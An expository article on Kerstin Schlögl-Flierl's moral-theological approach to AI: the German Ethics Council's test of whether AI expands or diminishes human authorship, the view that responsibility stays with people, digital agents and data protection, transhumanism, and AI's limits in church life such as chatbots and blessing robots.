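# Kerstin Schlögl-Flierl on artificial intelligence and digital technology: a Catholic moral theologian's approach

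## Her work, her discipline and the German Ethics Council's test for AI

Kerstin Schlögl-Flierl (born 1976) is a German Catholic theologian. She holds the chair of moral theology at the University of Augsburg and sits on the German Ethics Council, an independent body that advises the German parliament and government. She works on medical ethics, the dignity of vulnerable people, environmental ethics and artificial intelligence (AI). Her approach to AI is largely a shared one, since most of her texts on the subject have co-authors and their central question comes from an opinion that the Council's 24 members issued together in 2023. The approach consists of a question to ask about any use of AI, a view of the human being that explains why the question matters, limits on what people may hand over to machines, and a way of assigning responsibility.

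According to *Kerstin Schlögl-Flierl*, her profile on the German Ethics Council's website, she studied German literature and Catholic theology in Regensburg, with a year at the Gregorian University in Rome, and became professor in Augsburg in 2015. Since 2016 she has advised the German bishops' sub-commission on bioethics, and since 2023 she has been a corresponding member of the Pontifical Academy for Life. The Academy is a scientific body of the Holy See whose task is to study the promotion and defence of human life across disciplines, according to RSCJ International, the website of a Catholic women's order. The profile gives no end date for the chair or the Academy membership. She joined the Council in 2020 and is in her second term. Members serve for four years, so her term would run to late 2028. She was still a member on 21 May 2026, when the Council adopted *Protection, Participation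 and Empowerment of Children and Adolescents in the Digital World* (2026). Her declaration of interests also lists a post as principal investigator at the Center for Responsible AI Technologies, which the University of Augsburg runs with two Munich universities.

### Moral theology and Catholic social teaching

Moral theology is the branch of Catholic theology that studies how people should act and what kind of people they should be. It draws on the Bible, church teaching, philosophy and the empirical sciences. Many German-speaking moral theologians try to make arguments that non-believers can follow.

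German Catholic faculties usually have two chairs for ethics, one in moral theology and one in Christian social ethics. A moral theologian starts from the acting person and studies conscience, character, guilt, and decisions such as whether to end a treatment. A Christian social ethicist starts from institutions and asks whether a labour market, a pension system or a law is just. The fields overlap, and both groups belong to one professional association, which Schlögl-Flierl joined in 2014. AI raises questions of personal conduct, such as how far a doctor may rely on a diagnostic program, as well as institutional ones, such as who gets access to the program and who is liable for its errors. Schlögl-Flierl is a moral theologian, and with Alexander Merkl she wrote a textbook on the subject, *Moraltheologie kompakt* (2022).

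For questions about institutions, Catholic ethicists can turn to Catholic social teaching, which popes have developed since the late nineteenth century. It has four basic principles. Human dignity means that every person has a worth that does not depend on achievement or failure, so nobody may treat a person merely as a means. The common good is the set of conditions that allow every member of a society to flourish. Solidarity is the duty to stand up for one another, above all for those who are worst off. Subsidiarity means that a larger body, such as the state, should help a smaller one, such as a family or a town, to do its own work, and should not take over what the smaller one can manage.

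### The Council and its 2023 opinion

The Ethics Council's *Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor* (2024) describes its legal mandate as covering the ethical, social, scientific, medical and legal questions that arise from research, especially in the life sciences. The Council informs the public and encourages debate, and its opinions are not binding. It is not a church body, though four of its 24 members in March 2023 had doctorates in theology. The members also included a Protestant regional bishop and an Islamic theologian, but most were lawyers, physicians, natural scientists or philosophers.

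In October 2020 the president of the Bundestag, the German parliament, asked the Council to examine the relation between people and machines from the perspective of several disciplines. The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023) appeared in response on 20 March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The philosophers Julian Nida-Rümelin and Judith Simon spoke for the working group at the launch, according to the statements collected under the chair's name in Buyx (2023), *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*. A conference biography, DLD News' *Kerstin Schlögl-Flierl*, credits Schlögl-Flierl with a contribution to the paper, but no single argument in it is attributed to her. The test in the paper is the Council's, and she later applied it to new areas, including church life.

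She also returned to the subject with the philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald, another member of the 2023 Council. They published a ten-page article in the journal *Stimmen der Zeit*, *Der Mensch in der Maschine* ("The human being in the machine"), which is subtitled as an ethical assessment of AI (Schlögl-Flierl and Grunwald, 2025).

The Council argues from humanist philosophy, without theological premises, but its opinion resembles Catholic social teaching in some respects. The Council wants AI to assist human decision-making, not supplant it. This is similar to the principle of subsidiarity, under which the state should assist families and towns rather than take over their role. The Council's concern for disadvantaged groups is also consistent with the principle of solidarity. These similarities help explain why a moral theologian could adopt the Council's central question with little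 adjustment.

### How the test works

The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) asks whether a use of AI expands or diminishes human authorship and people's options for action, that is, their ability to act as responsible authors of their lives. This can be called the expand-or-diminish test. The key term in the German version, *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), is *Autorschaft* (authorship), the experience of oneself and others as the originators of what happens. The Council treats authorship as a basis of autonomy, since only someone who originates actions can guide them by self-chosen rules.

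The German Ethics Council first establishes how much of a human task has been transferred to a machine. A program for practising vocabulary takes over a small part of a teacher's work, an intelligent tutoring system a larger part, and a fully automated lesson all of it. The Council then examines how the transfer affects both the professionals who use the system and the people affected by the resulting decisions, because widening one group's options can narrow another's. The same person can also gain and lose at once. A social media feed sorted by an algorithm saves its reader time, but it also determines in advance what is relevant, which the reader might have judged differently.

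The Council lists expansion, diminishment and replacement together as its analytical matrix, but replacement describes how much human activity is transferred to machines, while the other two terms describe the effects of that transfer. At the launch, Buyx said more bluntly that AI must expand human possibilities, must not diminish them, and must not replace human beings. The Council is more permissive in the opinion itself. It rules out the complete replacement of human actors wherever a task depends on a personal encounter, as medical care and schooling do, even when staff are short. But it considers narrow substitution less of a problem in principle, provided the tool demonstrably widens people's skills. In medicine, the test can also create a duty to use AI. Once careful studies have shown that an application is better than conventional treatment, all relevant patient groups should have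 access to it.

Austria's AMAS system, one of the German Ethics Council's cases from public administration, predicts a person's prospects of returning to the job market. The Council grants that data-based tools can help caseworkers by giving intuitive assessments a firmer basis, correcting some of them and exposing old prejudices. Caseworkers can also lose out through automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than human judgement. If officials accept the forecast unchecked, a program that the office introduced as an aid effectively determines the outcome, and their authorship and responsibility gradually diminish without anyone having chosen this.

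The risks are greater for the jobseeker. A biased recommendation can deny someone opportunities without good reason. Even an accurate one can do harm if it replaces the conversation in which the caseworker and jobseeker work out what help is needed. The Council thinks this conversation can be critical to people's sense that they can achieve something, and warns that material help may have hardly any lasting effect without it. It also reports the criticism that AMAS puts the goals of a restrictive fiscal policy ahead of individual need.

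At the launch, Simon added that even if software may forecast with 99 per cent probability that someone will commit a crime, nobody can know whether the person in the room is the one in a hundred who will not. The same is true of a human official's hunch, so the point does not count against software alone. But a bias in software can affect far more people than one official's prejudice, because it applies to every case the program processes. The Council raises this danger in its discussion of predictive policing.

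The German Ethics Council still considers such systems justified in principle where they give decisions a firmer basis, but it attaches conditions. The more heavily a decision affects someone's legal position, the more attention the individual case needs. People must be able to inspect a decision and object to it. The Council also wants authorities to examine reversing the duty to give reasons, so that officials would have to justify following the program's recommendation instead of departing from it. Automation bias is comfortable largely because agreeing with the program takes no extra effort, and this change would remove that advantage.

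The test requires more than adding up gains and losses. The Council points out that in German law, weighing consequences never decides on its own what is lawful, because certain rights of the person hold unconditionally. Saving a thousand officials time therefore cannot justify violating one applicant's rights. Where no such right is violated, the Council does not say how to weigh one group's gain against another's loss, beyond calling for special care for vulnerable and disadvantaged people. Its own members, applying the same criterion, disagreed about systems that monitor pupils' attention and emotions in class. The Council as a whole was sceptical of the available technology, but some members would accept future systems if they demonstrably improved learning with a tolerable loss of privacy and autonomy, while others wanted a ban.

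A further difficulty is that the abilities one wants to measure change along with the tools. Social constructivists hold that societies shape technology to their own ends. Technological determinists hold that technology follows its own dynamics, above all economic ones, and that societies can only adapt. The Council finds both processes at work and speaks of co-evolution. It gives an example from social media. When Facebook gave wider distribution to posts that provoked vehement reactions, many political communications teams changed their tone because their old style, though still allowed, had become less effective.

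Doctors who leave a task to software for years may also lose the practice they need to check its results. Such diminishment can happen unintentionally, whereas full replacement is deliberate. One check before purchase is therefore not enough, and the Council recommends that users evaluate the real consequences early, adapt the system and train to keep their skills.

### Why responsibility stays with people

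The Council does not think technology should carry any of the blame, however deeply it shapes its users. Nida-Rümelin said at the launch that people can neither delegate their responsibility to machines nor share it with them.

For the German Ethics Council, an action in the strict sense is purposive, intentional and controlled, so an event does not count as an action merely because it changes the world. Machines have no intentions of their own, so they do not act, however complex their operations. Only natural persons who can act bear moral responsibility. Responsibility therefore lies with the people behind the system in their various roles and, where appropriate, with institutions. The Council accepts that machines that could act in the full sense could also bear responsibility and would have to be treated as persons, but it considers treating machines as persons inappropriate now and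 for the foreseeable future.

The argument depends on the premise about intentions. The Council defends it by arguing that human reason is embodied. On this view, thinking grows out of perception, feeling and a life shared with others, and a program has no such life. The main opponents are functionalists, who define a mental state by the role it plays and conclude that a computer could have one too. The Council replies that this leaves out what an experience feels like from within. It also cites the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment of the Chinese room, in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following precise instructions but understands none of them. A well-known functionalist answer is that the understanding belongs to the whole system, not to the person inside it. The Council rejects the functionalists' starting point more than it refutes their argument.

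The Council is also less certain in its written opinion than Buyx was when speaking. Buyx's short answer was no when asked whether a machine could ever match human intelligence or act with full intention, while the Council calls it "questionable" whether complex machines could ever reason as humans do. Either way, better performance does not in itself weaken the argument, because it concerns intentions rather than results.

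Responsibility lies with humans, but it still has to be settled which human bears it. The Council asks who is responsible, to whom, before which authority, for what, and under which norm. When a system is opaque, the first question is often the hardest to answer, because developers, buyers, users and supervisors all influence the outcome. The Council therefore wants institutions to divide responsibility deliberately, an approach it calls multi-actor responsibility. It also wants every technical process to end with a person who has the power to decide and is both able and obliged to answer for the decision. Automation bias is a constant threat to this arrangement, because an official who approves whatever the screen shows is only nominally making the decision.

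In June 2026, the Council applied the same idea of divided responsibility to children in the digital world. Simon was again the spokesperson, and Schlögl-Flierl is listed as one of 25 members, with no separate role. In its press release, *No blanket social media ban for children and teenagers* (2026), the German Ethics Council rejected a statutory minimum age for social media and called for protection in proportion to the risk of each service, including AI chatbots. It warned that a ban on social media alone could drive young people towards chatbots, which the law regulates even less. In the opinion itself, the Council leaves parents wide discretion over their own children's access, assigns platform operators a duty not to pursue profit at minors' expense, and makes the state responsible for turning that duty into enforceable law.

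## Human dignity, human limits and the digital agent

Anyone who asks whether a machine expands or diminishes human authorship already has some idea of what a human being is. The Council took its idea from humanist philosophy, while Schlögl-Flierl's is theological and emerges from two essays ten years apart. She wrote the earlier one, about the internet, alone and before her appointment in Augsburg, and the later one, about the technical improvement of human beings, with Alexander Flierl.

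### The agent and the person behind it

Schlögl-Flierl (2014), in *Web 3.0*, used a recipe for Kaiserschmarrn, a shredded Austrian pancake, to explain the future of the internet. In the early web, a user types the word into a search engine and lands on a recipe page. In the web of social networks, the user asks people in a forum or on Facebook to recommend a recipe. In the coming "Web 3.0", the user would send out an agent, a program that acts independently in the network on their behalf. The agent would have data on the user's allergies and preferences, check what was in the fridge, look for a suitable recipe and order the missing ingredients for home delivery.

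Schlögl-Flierl worried about what a digital agent does to its user's identity, though she did not object to its convenience. She had already seen this problem begin in the filter bubble, where users' clicks determine what a service offers them and the offer gradually shapes the users, who meet only topics and friends they already thought important. An agent goes further because it also orders and pays for things, and she asked whether its user then has one identity or two.

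For an answer she turned to the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur (1913–2005), who distinguished two senses of identity. Idem-identity is sameness. It rests on objective criteria of identification, according to the philosopher Calvin Schrag, quoted in First Things' *Identity and time*. A fingerprint is one example. Ipse-identity is selfhood, the constancy of someone who relates to their own life and stands by it. People show this constancy when they keep a promise after ten years, even though their tastes and opinions have changed.

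Schlögl-Flierl assigned ipse (selfhood) to the person and idem (sameness) to the agent. A person holds convictions that remain stable over time. An agent persists only as a thing does, because its program stays identifiable while the information it handles changes. Both belong to a user's digital identity, but the agent does not become a second self.

This is a free use of Ricoeur. For him, according to Metanexus' *Ethical and Aesthetical Identity*, personal identity results from a permanent dialectic between ipse and idem within one subject. Human beings have an idem side too, and assigning ipse to the person and idem to the program hides it. Claude Romano, in *Identity and selfhood*, goes further and doubts that selfhood is a form of identity. This arguably helps her case, because if being a self is different from staying the same, an agent that stays the same for years is no closer to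 being a self.

She therefore demanded that people keep tying the agent back to the person, which she called the feedback function of personal identity. Her reason is partly theological. Christians understand the human being as a creature in relationship, because God enters into relationship with people, accepts them and meets them with love. A user whom others know only as a bundle of data does not fit that understanding. She also asked what responsibility people can still bear once they no longer control the data about themselves.

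She added that the agent's autonomy is limited because the agent always works from its user's personal data. This is the most dated part of her argument, now that programs exist that search, compare and place orders for their users. She expected agents to develop from a web whose search functions had resolved the ambiguities of language. Today's agents mostly run on large language models, whose abilities come from text by countless other people and from a developer's training. The user's allergies and preferences add only a little to this. In any case, the origin of an agent's data is weak evidence of how independently it acts, since people also learn most of what they know from others.

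Her essay already contained a stronger reason. She quotes the philosopher of science Klaus Mainzer, who defined agents as programs that adapt themselves to the wishes and goals of a human user. On this definition, an agent's autonomy is limited because it pursues someone else's goals, whatever data it uses to do so. That still holds for an agent that buys groceries, however capable it is.

The demand for a tie to the person has become more urgent and more practical. In 2014 it was chiefly a point about how to think of identity. Now somebody has to build the tie, for instance by requiring confirmation before the agent makes a payment, keeping a record of what it did and providing a way to withdraw its access. The pairing of person and agent also leaves out a third party, the agent's supplier. If an agent chooses one shop's eggs because the shop pays the supplier, it acts in the user's name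 but in somebody else's interest, and no amount of personal data in the system prevents that.

### Control over personal data

This tie also exists in law. The right to informational self-determination means that people may in principle decide for themselves who collects and uses data about them. Schlögl-Flierl traces it to a 1983 ruling on the German census. She attributes the ruling to the Federal Court of Justice, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, but it came from the Federal Constitutional Court. As Rouvroy and Poullet (2009) recount in *The Right to Informational Self-Determination and the Value of Self-Development*, parliament had adopted the Census Act unanimously, several associations challenged it, and the court declared certain provisions unconstitutional.

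The judges derived this right, which the constitution does not mention, from the general right of personality together with the guarantee of human dignity, according to the headnotes of the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983). The state may restrict the right where an overriding public interest requires this and a clear, constitutional statute allows it. The court therefore upheld most of the census. As IAPP's *Privacy Law and History* (2013) reports, it forbade the authorities to pass census data to local governments for updating their registers of residents, because the state had collected the data for statistics.

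Schlögl-Flierl argues that the networked web makes the right more important, because no data will be trivial any longer. Separate collections can combine into a nearly complete picture of a personality, and the person can hardly check whether the picture is correct or who uses it. In the case of the recipe agent, a shopping list that reveals little on its own reveals a good deal about someone's health and household when combined with a list of allergies and the contents of a fridge.

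She does not treat the right as ownership. People develop within a community and depend on communication, so information about them is also a picture of social reality that others may have reason to use. Ethically, one has to weigh the interest in secrecy against the interest in use. Besides protecting individuals, data protection aims to limit the power of those who hold large amounts of information.

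This second aim explains why she thinks virtues alone are not enough. Asking users to be moderate and disclose less does not change how companies gather and store the data. Her example is Facebook, which stored data partly illegally and could be pressured only through publicity. Users also depend on the technology and cannot simply avoid it. Rules for single acts fail because no user can follow all the paths that data take, and the old model of one sender and one recipient, each with clear duties, no longer fits. She also rejects a separate ethics for each role (provider, user, administrator, agent), because it would not account for how the network connects these roles.

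She proposes clear, enforceable rules for the centres where information accumulates, along with education for individuals. Users should learn, for example, to consider three audiences before they post anything: the people they have in mind, the people the post actually reaches, and everyone who could technically gain access, including the provider. Such education helps less with agents. A user can stop and think before posting a photograph, but an agent may pass on data many times during one errand after its user agreed once at the start. Protection then depends more on rules for suppliers, and she says little about what those rules should contain.

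Schlögl-Flierl writes that every technology is neutral at first and that people can use it for good or ill. This is hard to reconcile with her own account of the filter bubble, in which the filter changes its users whether or not anyone means them harm. The Council's later idea of co-evolution, in which people and technology shape each other, fits that example better than her claim of neutrality does.

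### The image of God and the wish to overcome limits

In the later essay, *KI, moderne Technik und menschliche Selbstoptimierung* ("AI, modern technology and human self-optimisation"), Flierl and Schlögl-Flierl (2024) describe transhumanism as a movement that regards human evolution as unfinished and wants to perfect people by technical means. They sum up its goal with the title of Yuval Noah Harari's book *Homo Deus*, the human being as god. AI plays a small part in the essay despite its title, and most of the argument concerns prostheses, drugs and other interventions in the body.

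Their answer starts from Genesis 1:27, where God creates human beings in his image. As his image, they represent God but are not gods themselves. Representatives are free and therefore responsible for what they do. The next verse contains what theologians call the cultural mandate. People are not simply at the mercy of creation, and God calls them to help shape it responsibly. The human body is part of creation, so the mandate also covers work on the body.

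Flierl and Schlögl-Flierl complete this confident picture with an account of limits. Illness, disability, limited understanding and threats to freedom are part of human life. People also fall short of what is good and just, sometimes because social and political structures make this likely. They can take a stance towards their limits and work to overcome them. Flierl and Schlögl-Flierl call this way of living *Bewährung*, roughly "proving oneself", in which a person wrestles with reality and keeps adjusting their view of life to it. In their reading, transhumanism seems to promise a way out of this process.

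The hope of resurrection is the most important step in the argument for dignity. Christians hope that God will take up and complete what they cannot complete themselves. Because they do not have to redeem themselves, they keep their dignity even in their limits, inadequacies and failure. The authors add that nobody has to give up trying to improve their life because of this.

A last premise is the unity of body and soul. People do not merely own a body from which they could detach themselves, so anyone who alters the body should ask how the change affects the person's mental and spiritual development. On this view, a purely mental existence, such as the "upload" of a mind to a computer, seems hard to imagine. The premise is close to the Council's argument that human reason is embodied, and a reader can accept most of it without believing in a soul.

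None of this leads to a ban on digital technology or AI. Flierl and Schlögl-Flierl agree with the theologian Magnus Striet, whom they quote at length. Striet accepts that belief in creation brings a duty to preserve it, but he argues that if God wants people to be free, they may and should use their freedom to develop culture, including technology. On this view, digital technology and AI need constant control, but there is no theological argument against them in principle. Flierl and Schlögl-Flierl can hardly reject this conclusion, because they read Genesis as giving human beings a mandate to shape the world, and so cannot object to a tool merely because it helps people do so.

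Striet's argument concerns technology as such and does not show that any particular system is acceptable, since people have also used their freedom to build weapons. Nor does it justify every aim that people pursue with technology. The objection to *Homo Deus* is theological and in principle, but it applies to the wish to be one's own god, not to the hearing implant.

### Four borrowed virtues

Since theology does not forbid the technology, Flierl and Schlögl-Flierl look for guidance in virtue ethics, which asks what kind of person one should be in order to do good. They consider the classical lists of virtues, such as the cardinal virtues, problematic from today's standpoint. Instead, they adopt justice, honesty, responsibility and care from Thilo Hagendorff, a secular ethicist of technology.

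Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, had developed the four virtues for people who build and manage AI. He thought that guidelines had little effect on what developers do, and cited research in which knowledge of ethical principles made no measurable difference to behaviour. He therefore derived the virtues from the principles that recur in surveys of AI guidelines, asking which character trait would lead people to fulfil each principle of their own accord. A just developer will try to avoid discriminatory results, and an honest one will disclose technical shortcomings. Responsibility and care cover principles such as accountability and safety.

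Flierl and Schlögl-Flierl shift these virtues from developers to people who are considering improving their own bodies or minds. Justice now means not using an enhancement as an unfair advantage, as in doping, or to gain power over others. Honesty includes admitting one's own limits, and the authors suggest that the hope of abolishing death is more a wish than a realistic prospect. Responsibility means respecting limits and accepting that anyone who crosses one must justify doing so. Care remains a sense of what other people need. The authors also consider the reverse, that an enhancement might make virtues easier to acquire.

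Theology changes some of these virtues more than others. Justice and care would read the same in a secular essay. Theology adds a motive for honesty, because people who believe that failure cannot take away their dignity have less reason to hide their failures, though a Kantian who thinks dignity is unconditional could have a similar motive. Responsibility changes most. For Hagendorff it means feeling liable for the results of one's work. A duty to respect limits is different, and it requires a reason why limits deserve respect. Flierl and Schlögl-Flierl find one in their view of human beings as creatures, but they also say that people may work to overcome their limits. They give no criterion for telling the limits one should accept from those one may push back. Their account would help someone deciding whether to take a drug that improves concentration see which questions to ask, but it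 wouldn't answer them.

The hope of resurrection is the premise that a non-believer cannot adopt. It adds no rule, but it can relieve people of the pressure to perfect themselves. The authors differ most clearly on this point from a secular ethicist who recommends the same four virtues.

They also left out two useful virtues, prudence and fortitude, which Hagendorff adds because good intentions often fail. Prudence helps people notice their own biases and self-deception, and fortitude helps them resist pressure from colleagues, superiors and circumstances. Both would suit the subject of enhancement, where someone may want a stimulant mainly because everyone else in the office takes one. Together with justice, they make up three of the four cardinal virtues, so most of the traditional list that Flierl and Schlögl-Flierl set aside appears in their secular source. The fourth, moderation, had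 a limited role in the 2014 essay.

### The transhumanist reply

The 2024 essay appears in a collection on Christian humanism, Vogt and Frankenreiter's *Mensch werden* (2024), which also includes a chapter by Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a philosopher at John Cabot University in Rome who defends transhumanism and shares many of its central ideas. He says transhumanists want to extend people's present limits through technical innovation because this makes a flourishing life more likely. He finds mind uploading highly implausible and considers it a caricature to portray transhumanists as people who want to become immortal on a hard disk.

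Sorgner also does not believe that the mind can be separated from the body. He regards reason as part of the evolved body and language as an "upgrade" that parents pass on to their children, and concludes that human beings have always been cyborgs, in the sense of steered organisms. Flierl and Schlögl-Flierl therefore do not differ from him on the unity of body and mind, and their remarks on uploading and the conquest of death apply to other transhumanists.

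The main disagreement is about limits. Sorgner sees no moral merit in playing "genetic roulette" and considers active intervention the appropriate response to new technical possibilities. If he is right, natural limits result from chance, and leaving them in place needs as much justification as changing them. Flierl and Schlögl-Flierl put the burden of proof on the person who crosses a limit. They can defend this if limits belong to a life in which people prove themselves before God. Without that premise, they would have to argue case by case from risks and side effects, which Sorgner could also do. The two sides also differ over the status of non-human beings. According to Sorgner, most transhumanists want to count some of them as persons, whereas Genesis mentions the image of God only in connection with humans.

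Markus Vogt, a Catholic social ethicist in Munich and co-editor of the volume, answers Sorgner. He welcomes medical devices such as cochlear implants and rejects blanket bans, but he points out that transhumanists quite often do hope for uploading. He also objects that evolution is no guide to what is morally right. This is a serious problem for Sorgner, who says that an evolutionary world view suggests the movement's moral demands. Vogt argues less convincingly that transhumanists cannot justify their liberal politics, because human rights are rooted in the humanist picture of the person. Philosophers have also tried to ground rights in interests or in agreement, and a transhumanist could follow them.

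Sorgner's position on personal data is directly opposed to that of the 2014 essay. He wants the state to collect personalised digital data, sell them to companies in depersonalised form and spend the profits on a shared good such as public health insurance. He warns that European data protection will lead to economic decline. The census judgment would not rule out every scheme of this kind, since a statute may restrict the right for an overriding public interest. But the judges wanted to protect people against unlimited collection and sharing, and Sorgner's proposal depends on collecting as much data as possible. It would also concentrate information with a single actor, and Schlögl-Flierl thought data protection should limit the power that comes with such concentration.

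## What may be delegated to machines: church life and papal teaching

Flierl and Schlögl-Flierl concluded in 2024 that theology has no objection to AI in principle, but that leaves open which tasks a machine may take over. A year later, Schlögl-Flierl took up this question for the Church's own work with Patrick Lindermüller, a pastoral worker who is writing his doctorate at her chair. *Ein Raum unendlicher Weite und Tiefe* ("A space of infinite breadth and depth"; Lindermüller and Schlögl-Flierl 2025) appeared in the journal of the German conference of religious superiors. The two define church life broadly because they want to give readers ideas for using AI as well as a way to judge those uses.

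### From authorship to the capacity for faith

The two authors adapt the Council's question whether AI expands or diminishes people's ability to act. In church life, they argue, AI should expand the capacity for faith (*Glaubensfähigkeit*). They don't formally define this capacity, but they come closest when they demand that every use of AI keep the human being at its centre, in relationship with God, the surrounding world and other people. In Christian teaching, faith itself is a gift, so no program could produce it. Expanding the capacity for faith is a more modest aim, because a person needs words, experiences and company in which faith can grow, and a program might help with those.

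The new criterion can give different results from the old one. Suppose a chatbot helps a seventeen-year-old set out clearly why she no longer believes in God. It has expanded her authorship. It has also expanded her capacity for faith if that means the ability to take a free and considered position on religion, but not if it means the likelihood that she will stay in the Church. Lindermüller and Schlögl-Flierl lean towards the first meaning when they connect religious education with freedom of belief. But they also hope that AI can help counter the erosion of church life, and a pastor worried about low attendance may apply the second meaning without noticing.

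They keep the Council's view that final responsibility (*Letztverantwortung*) for a decision belongs to people alone, whatever a machine contributed to it. The reason they report is that AI cannot reproduce the human capacity for morality, though they add "so far, at any rate". This reservation causes more trouble in their later argument about blessing.

### Four fields of church life

AI can be used in many ways to prepare people for the sacraments. A voice assistant can help them phrase a prayer or ritual themselves, or put a biblical idea into their own words. Virtual reality can let a group act out a biblical scene, which the authors compare to a pilgrimage. People who are ill or working abroad can join from a distance. The tool must lead beyond itself to the relationship between God and people, since the technology is fascinating enough to become the main attraction. A church should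 also ask which tasks need a first-person perspective, the standpoint of someone who speaks and commits as an embodied "I", because the authors think machines only simulate it.

Machines must not replace the sacraments themselves, according to *KI-rche der Zukunft*, which the authors cite. This paper by the Landeskomitee der Katholiken in Bayern (the Bavarian Catholics' state committee) is about the responsible use of AI in Church and society.

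AI can help chaplains in hospitals, prisons and similar settings by translating Bible stories into plain language or a foreign one and relating them to the life of a patient or prisoner. The authors also imagine robots that help people with progressive paralysis attend Mass or a Bible group. They take therapy chatbots such as Woebot as a model for conversational programs, but think clients should not be left alone with them. Either a professional responsible for the case should monitor the program, or there should be supervision during or after its use.

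The supervisor has to check the output for bias, such as gender stereotypes in a retold Bible story or prejudices about prisoners and people with addictions. The supervisor also has to check whether the program responds appropriately to basic human experiences such as ageing and failure. The authors warn that automation bias can reverse this relationship, so that the pastor has to justify departing from the output but not following it.

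The choice between live monitoring and later review matters more than the authors acknowledge. If a prisoner tells a chatbot that he wants to die, a review the following week comes too late. Live monitoring avoids the delay, but it means someone else reads what the prisoner may have confided only because he thought nobody would. They raise data protection as a concern for schools but not for these conversations, where people have at least as much to lose.

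In religious education, which the German constitution establishes as a school subject, an AI assistant can adapt exercises to each pupil. If machines take over some of the factual teaching, teachers gain time for the relationships that help pupils work out who they are. The authors cite a South Korean project in which teachers reported having more time for creative and demanding lessons. This is encouraging, but it reflects the teachers' impressions and doesn't measure what pupils learned. Schools should check whether the tool encourages pupils' intellectual and spiritual creativity, what data pupils must disclose, who can access it, and whether the system perpetuates prejudice.

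Lindermüller and Schlögl-Flierl are sceptical about full classroom analytics, which continuously evaluates data on pupils' behaviour in class, because it seems to minimise pupils' personal freedom. Members of the Council had disagreed about systems that track attention and emotions. The two authors side with the sceptics but do not call for a ban. Their position is stronger for religion lessons, because a pupil who knows that software is recording her mood has a reason to keep her doubts about God to herself.

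In the liturgy, speech recognition can turn what the priest says into text for people with impaired hearing, and a running description can help people with impaired sight follow the service. Robotic systems can assist priests, readers and altar servers who have disabilities. Pastors have to check whether such aids strengthen the capacity for faith. Only human beings may administer the sacraments and give blessings.

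AI may also help with sermons, for example by relating them to the lives of the congregation. The authors leave open whether a sermon written entirely by ChatGPT can always do what a sermon should, but their question about the first-person perspective suggests that it can't always. A preacher can use a program to look up the background of a parable. But the program has no hopes of its own, so if she tells the congregation what she hopes for in words it wrote, she is pretending unless she shares that hope.

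### Father Justin

In April 2024 Catholic Answers, which Lindermüller and Schlögl-Flierl describe as a conservative Catholic website in the United States, launched a chatbot named "Father Justin" to answer questions about the Catholic faith and church life. Users were so shocked that the organisation had to withdraw it as an online pastor after two days. Lindermüller and Schlögl-Flierl use the example to show that AI has arrived in church life, but do not apply their own test to it.

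The test would probably give different results for the service and the role. A program that answers questions about doctrine is similar to the research tools the authors accept in schools, as long as somebody checks its answers. The title "Father" and the job of pastor are harder to defend, because they suggest an ordained man who can take responsibility for what he tells people. The outcry alone does not show that the program diminished anyone's capacity for faith, since users might have objected to a useful tool simply because it was new.

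The Ruhr-Universität Bochum lecture slides *Potentiale der KI in der Krisenintervention* describe a Protestant experiment in which an avatar of Martin Luther answered questions on YouTube for Reformation Day 2023 with the help of ChatGPT. One subject was Luther's treatise *On the Jews and Their Lies*. If such an avatar expressed regret for the treatise, no person would feel that regret, but a historian who explained the treatise in her own name could take responsibility for what she said.

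### Why a machine cannot bless

BlessU-2 was a robot that gave blessings during the 500th anniversary of the Reformation in 2017. Researchers who accompanied the project observed that a robot cannot replace at least one feature of a human encounter, the living eyes of the person who blesses. The two authors take this observation, and much of their argument about blessing, from the theological ethicist Andreas Lob-Hüdepohl, who also belonged to the 2023 Council. In *Seelsorge durch 'Spriritual-Carebots'*, Lob-Hüdepohl (2024) also used the Council's criterion, asking whether blessing robots and religious chatbots increase or diminish people's capacity for self-determined action.

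The argument starts from the idea that a person who blesses another deliberately wishes them something good, such as happiness, protection or encouragement, and commits to doing everything possible to bring it about. A blessing is therefore a speech act, like a promise, meaning that saying the words also performs an action. It is also religious, because the person who blesses expresses the saving presence of God with body and mind, in the first person. Machine learning systems based on "weak AI" have no will, mind or feelings, so they cannot bless, at least as things stand today.

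The premise about commitment is too strong. A priest who blesses four hundred people at the end of Mass does not commit to doing everything he can for each of them. In Catholic teaching, the good in a blessing comes from God, and the blessing relies on the prayer of the Church more than on what the priest does afterwards. But the argument also works with the weaker premise that whoever gives a blessing must at least mean it, because a system without a will cannot mean anything.

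Lindermüller and Schlögl-Flierl also suppose that nobody would want a blessing that lacked this commitment. This is a guess about people's behaviour, and BlessU-2 counts somewhat against it, although some visitors may have come out of curiosity. People can evidently also find comfort without commitment. In a 2024 experiment by the German broadcaster MDR, which Ruhr-Universität Bochum also describes, an AI system consoled participants in the roles of best friend, therapist and priest. Lindermüller and Schlögl-Flierl can accept this, because a person may feel better after hearing a promise that nobody made and nobody has to keep.

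A machine can still carry a blessing from one person to another. The Pope's Easter blessing reaches people by radio and television, and they understand that it comes from the Pope. A pastor could likewise record a blessing for a robot to play in a hospital ward. The robot would only deliver the pastor's blessing, much as a letter does. The argument gives no reason to forbid this. The observation about living eyes might be a reason, but it would apply equally to broadcasts and to the digital participation that the authors recommend for the sick.

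The same distinction explains why they can let AI draft prayers and addresses for baptisms, weddings and funerals. Christians have always prayed in words that other people wrote, above all in the Psalms. But the person who says the words must stand behind them. A minister who delivers a generated text at a funeral without having read it beforehand fails this requirement, even if the text fits the dead person's life well.

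### What AI progress changes

To explain what machines lack, the authors quote Lob-Hüdepohl's list of human abilities: inductive reasoning, spatial imagination, associative memory, verbal understanding, empathy, humour, self-irony, and reason, which they link to moral responsibility. They write that so far only human beings have these abilities, and that machines simulate them at best.

This is out of date for the first part of the list. AI models in late 2026 infer patterns from examples, answer detailed questions about long texts and solve research problems in mathematics that people had failed to solve for decades. The objection that they only simulate reasoning does not change this, because a simulated calculation that produces the right result is a calculation, unlike a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet. Inductive reasoning and verbal understanding are more like calculations,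 at least for a chaplain who wants to know whether a program can summarise a conversation or notice that a patient has stopped mentioning his daughter.

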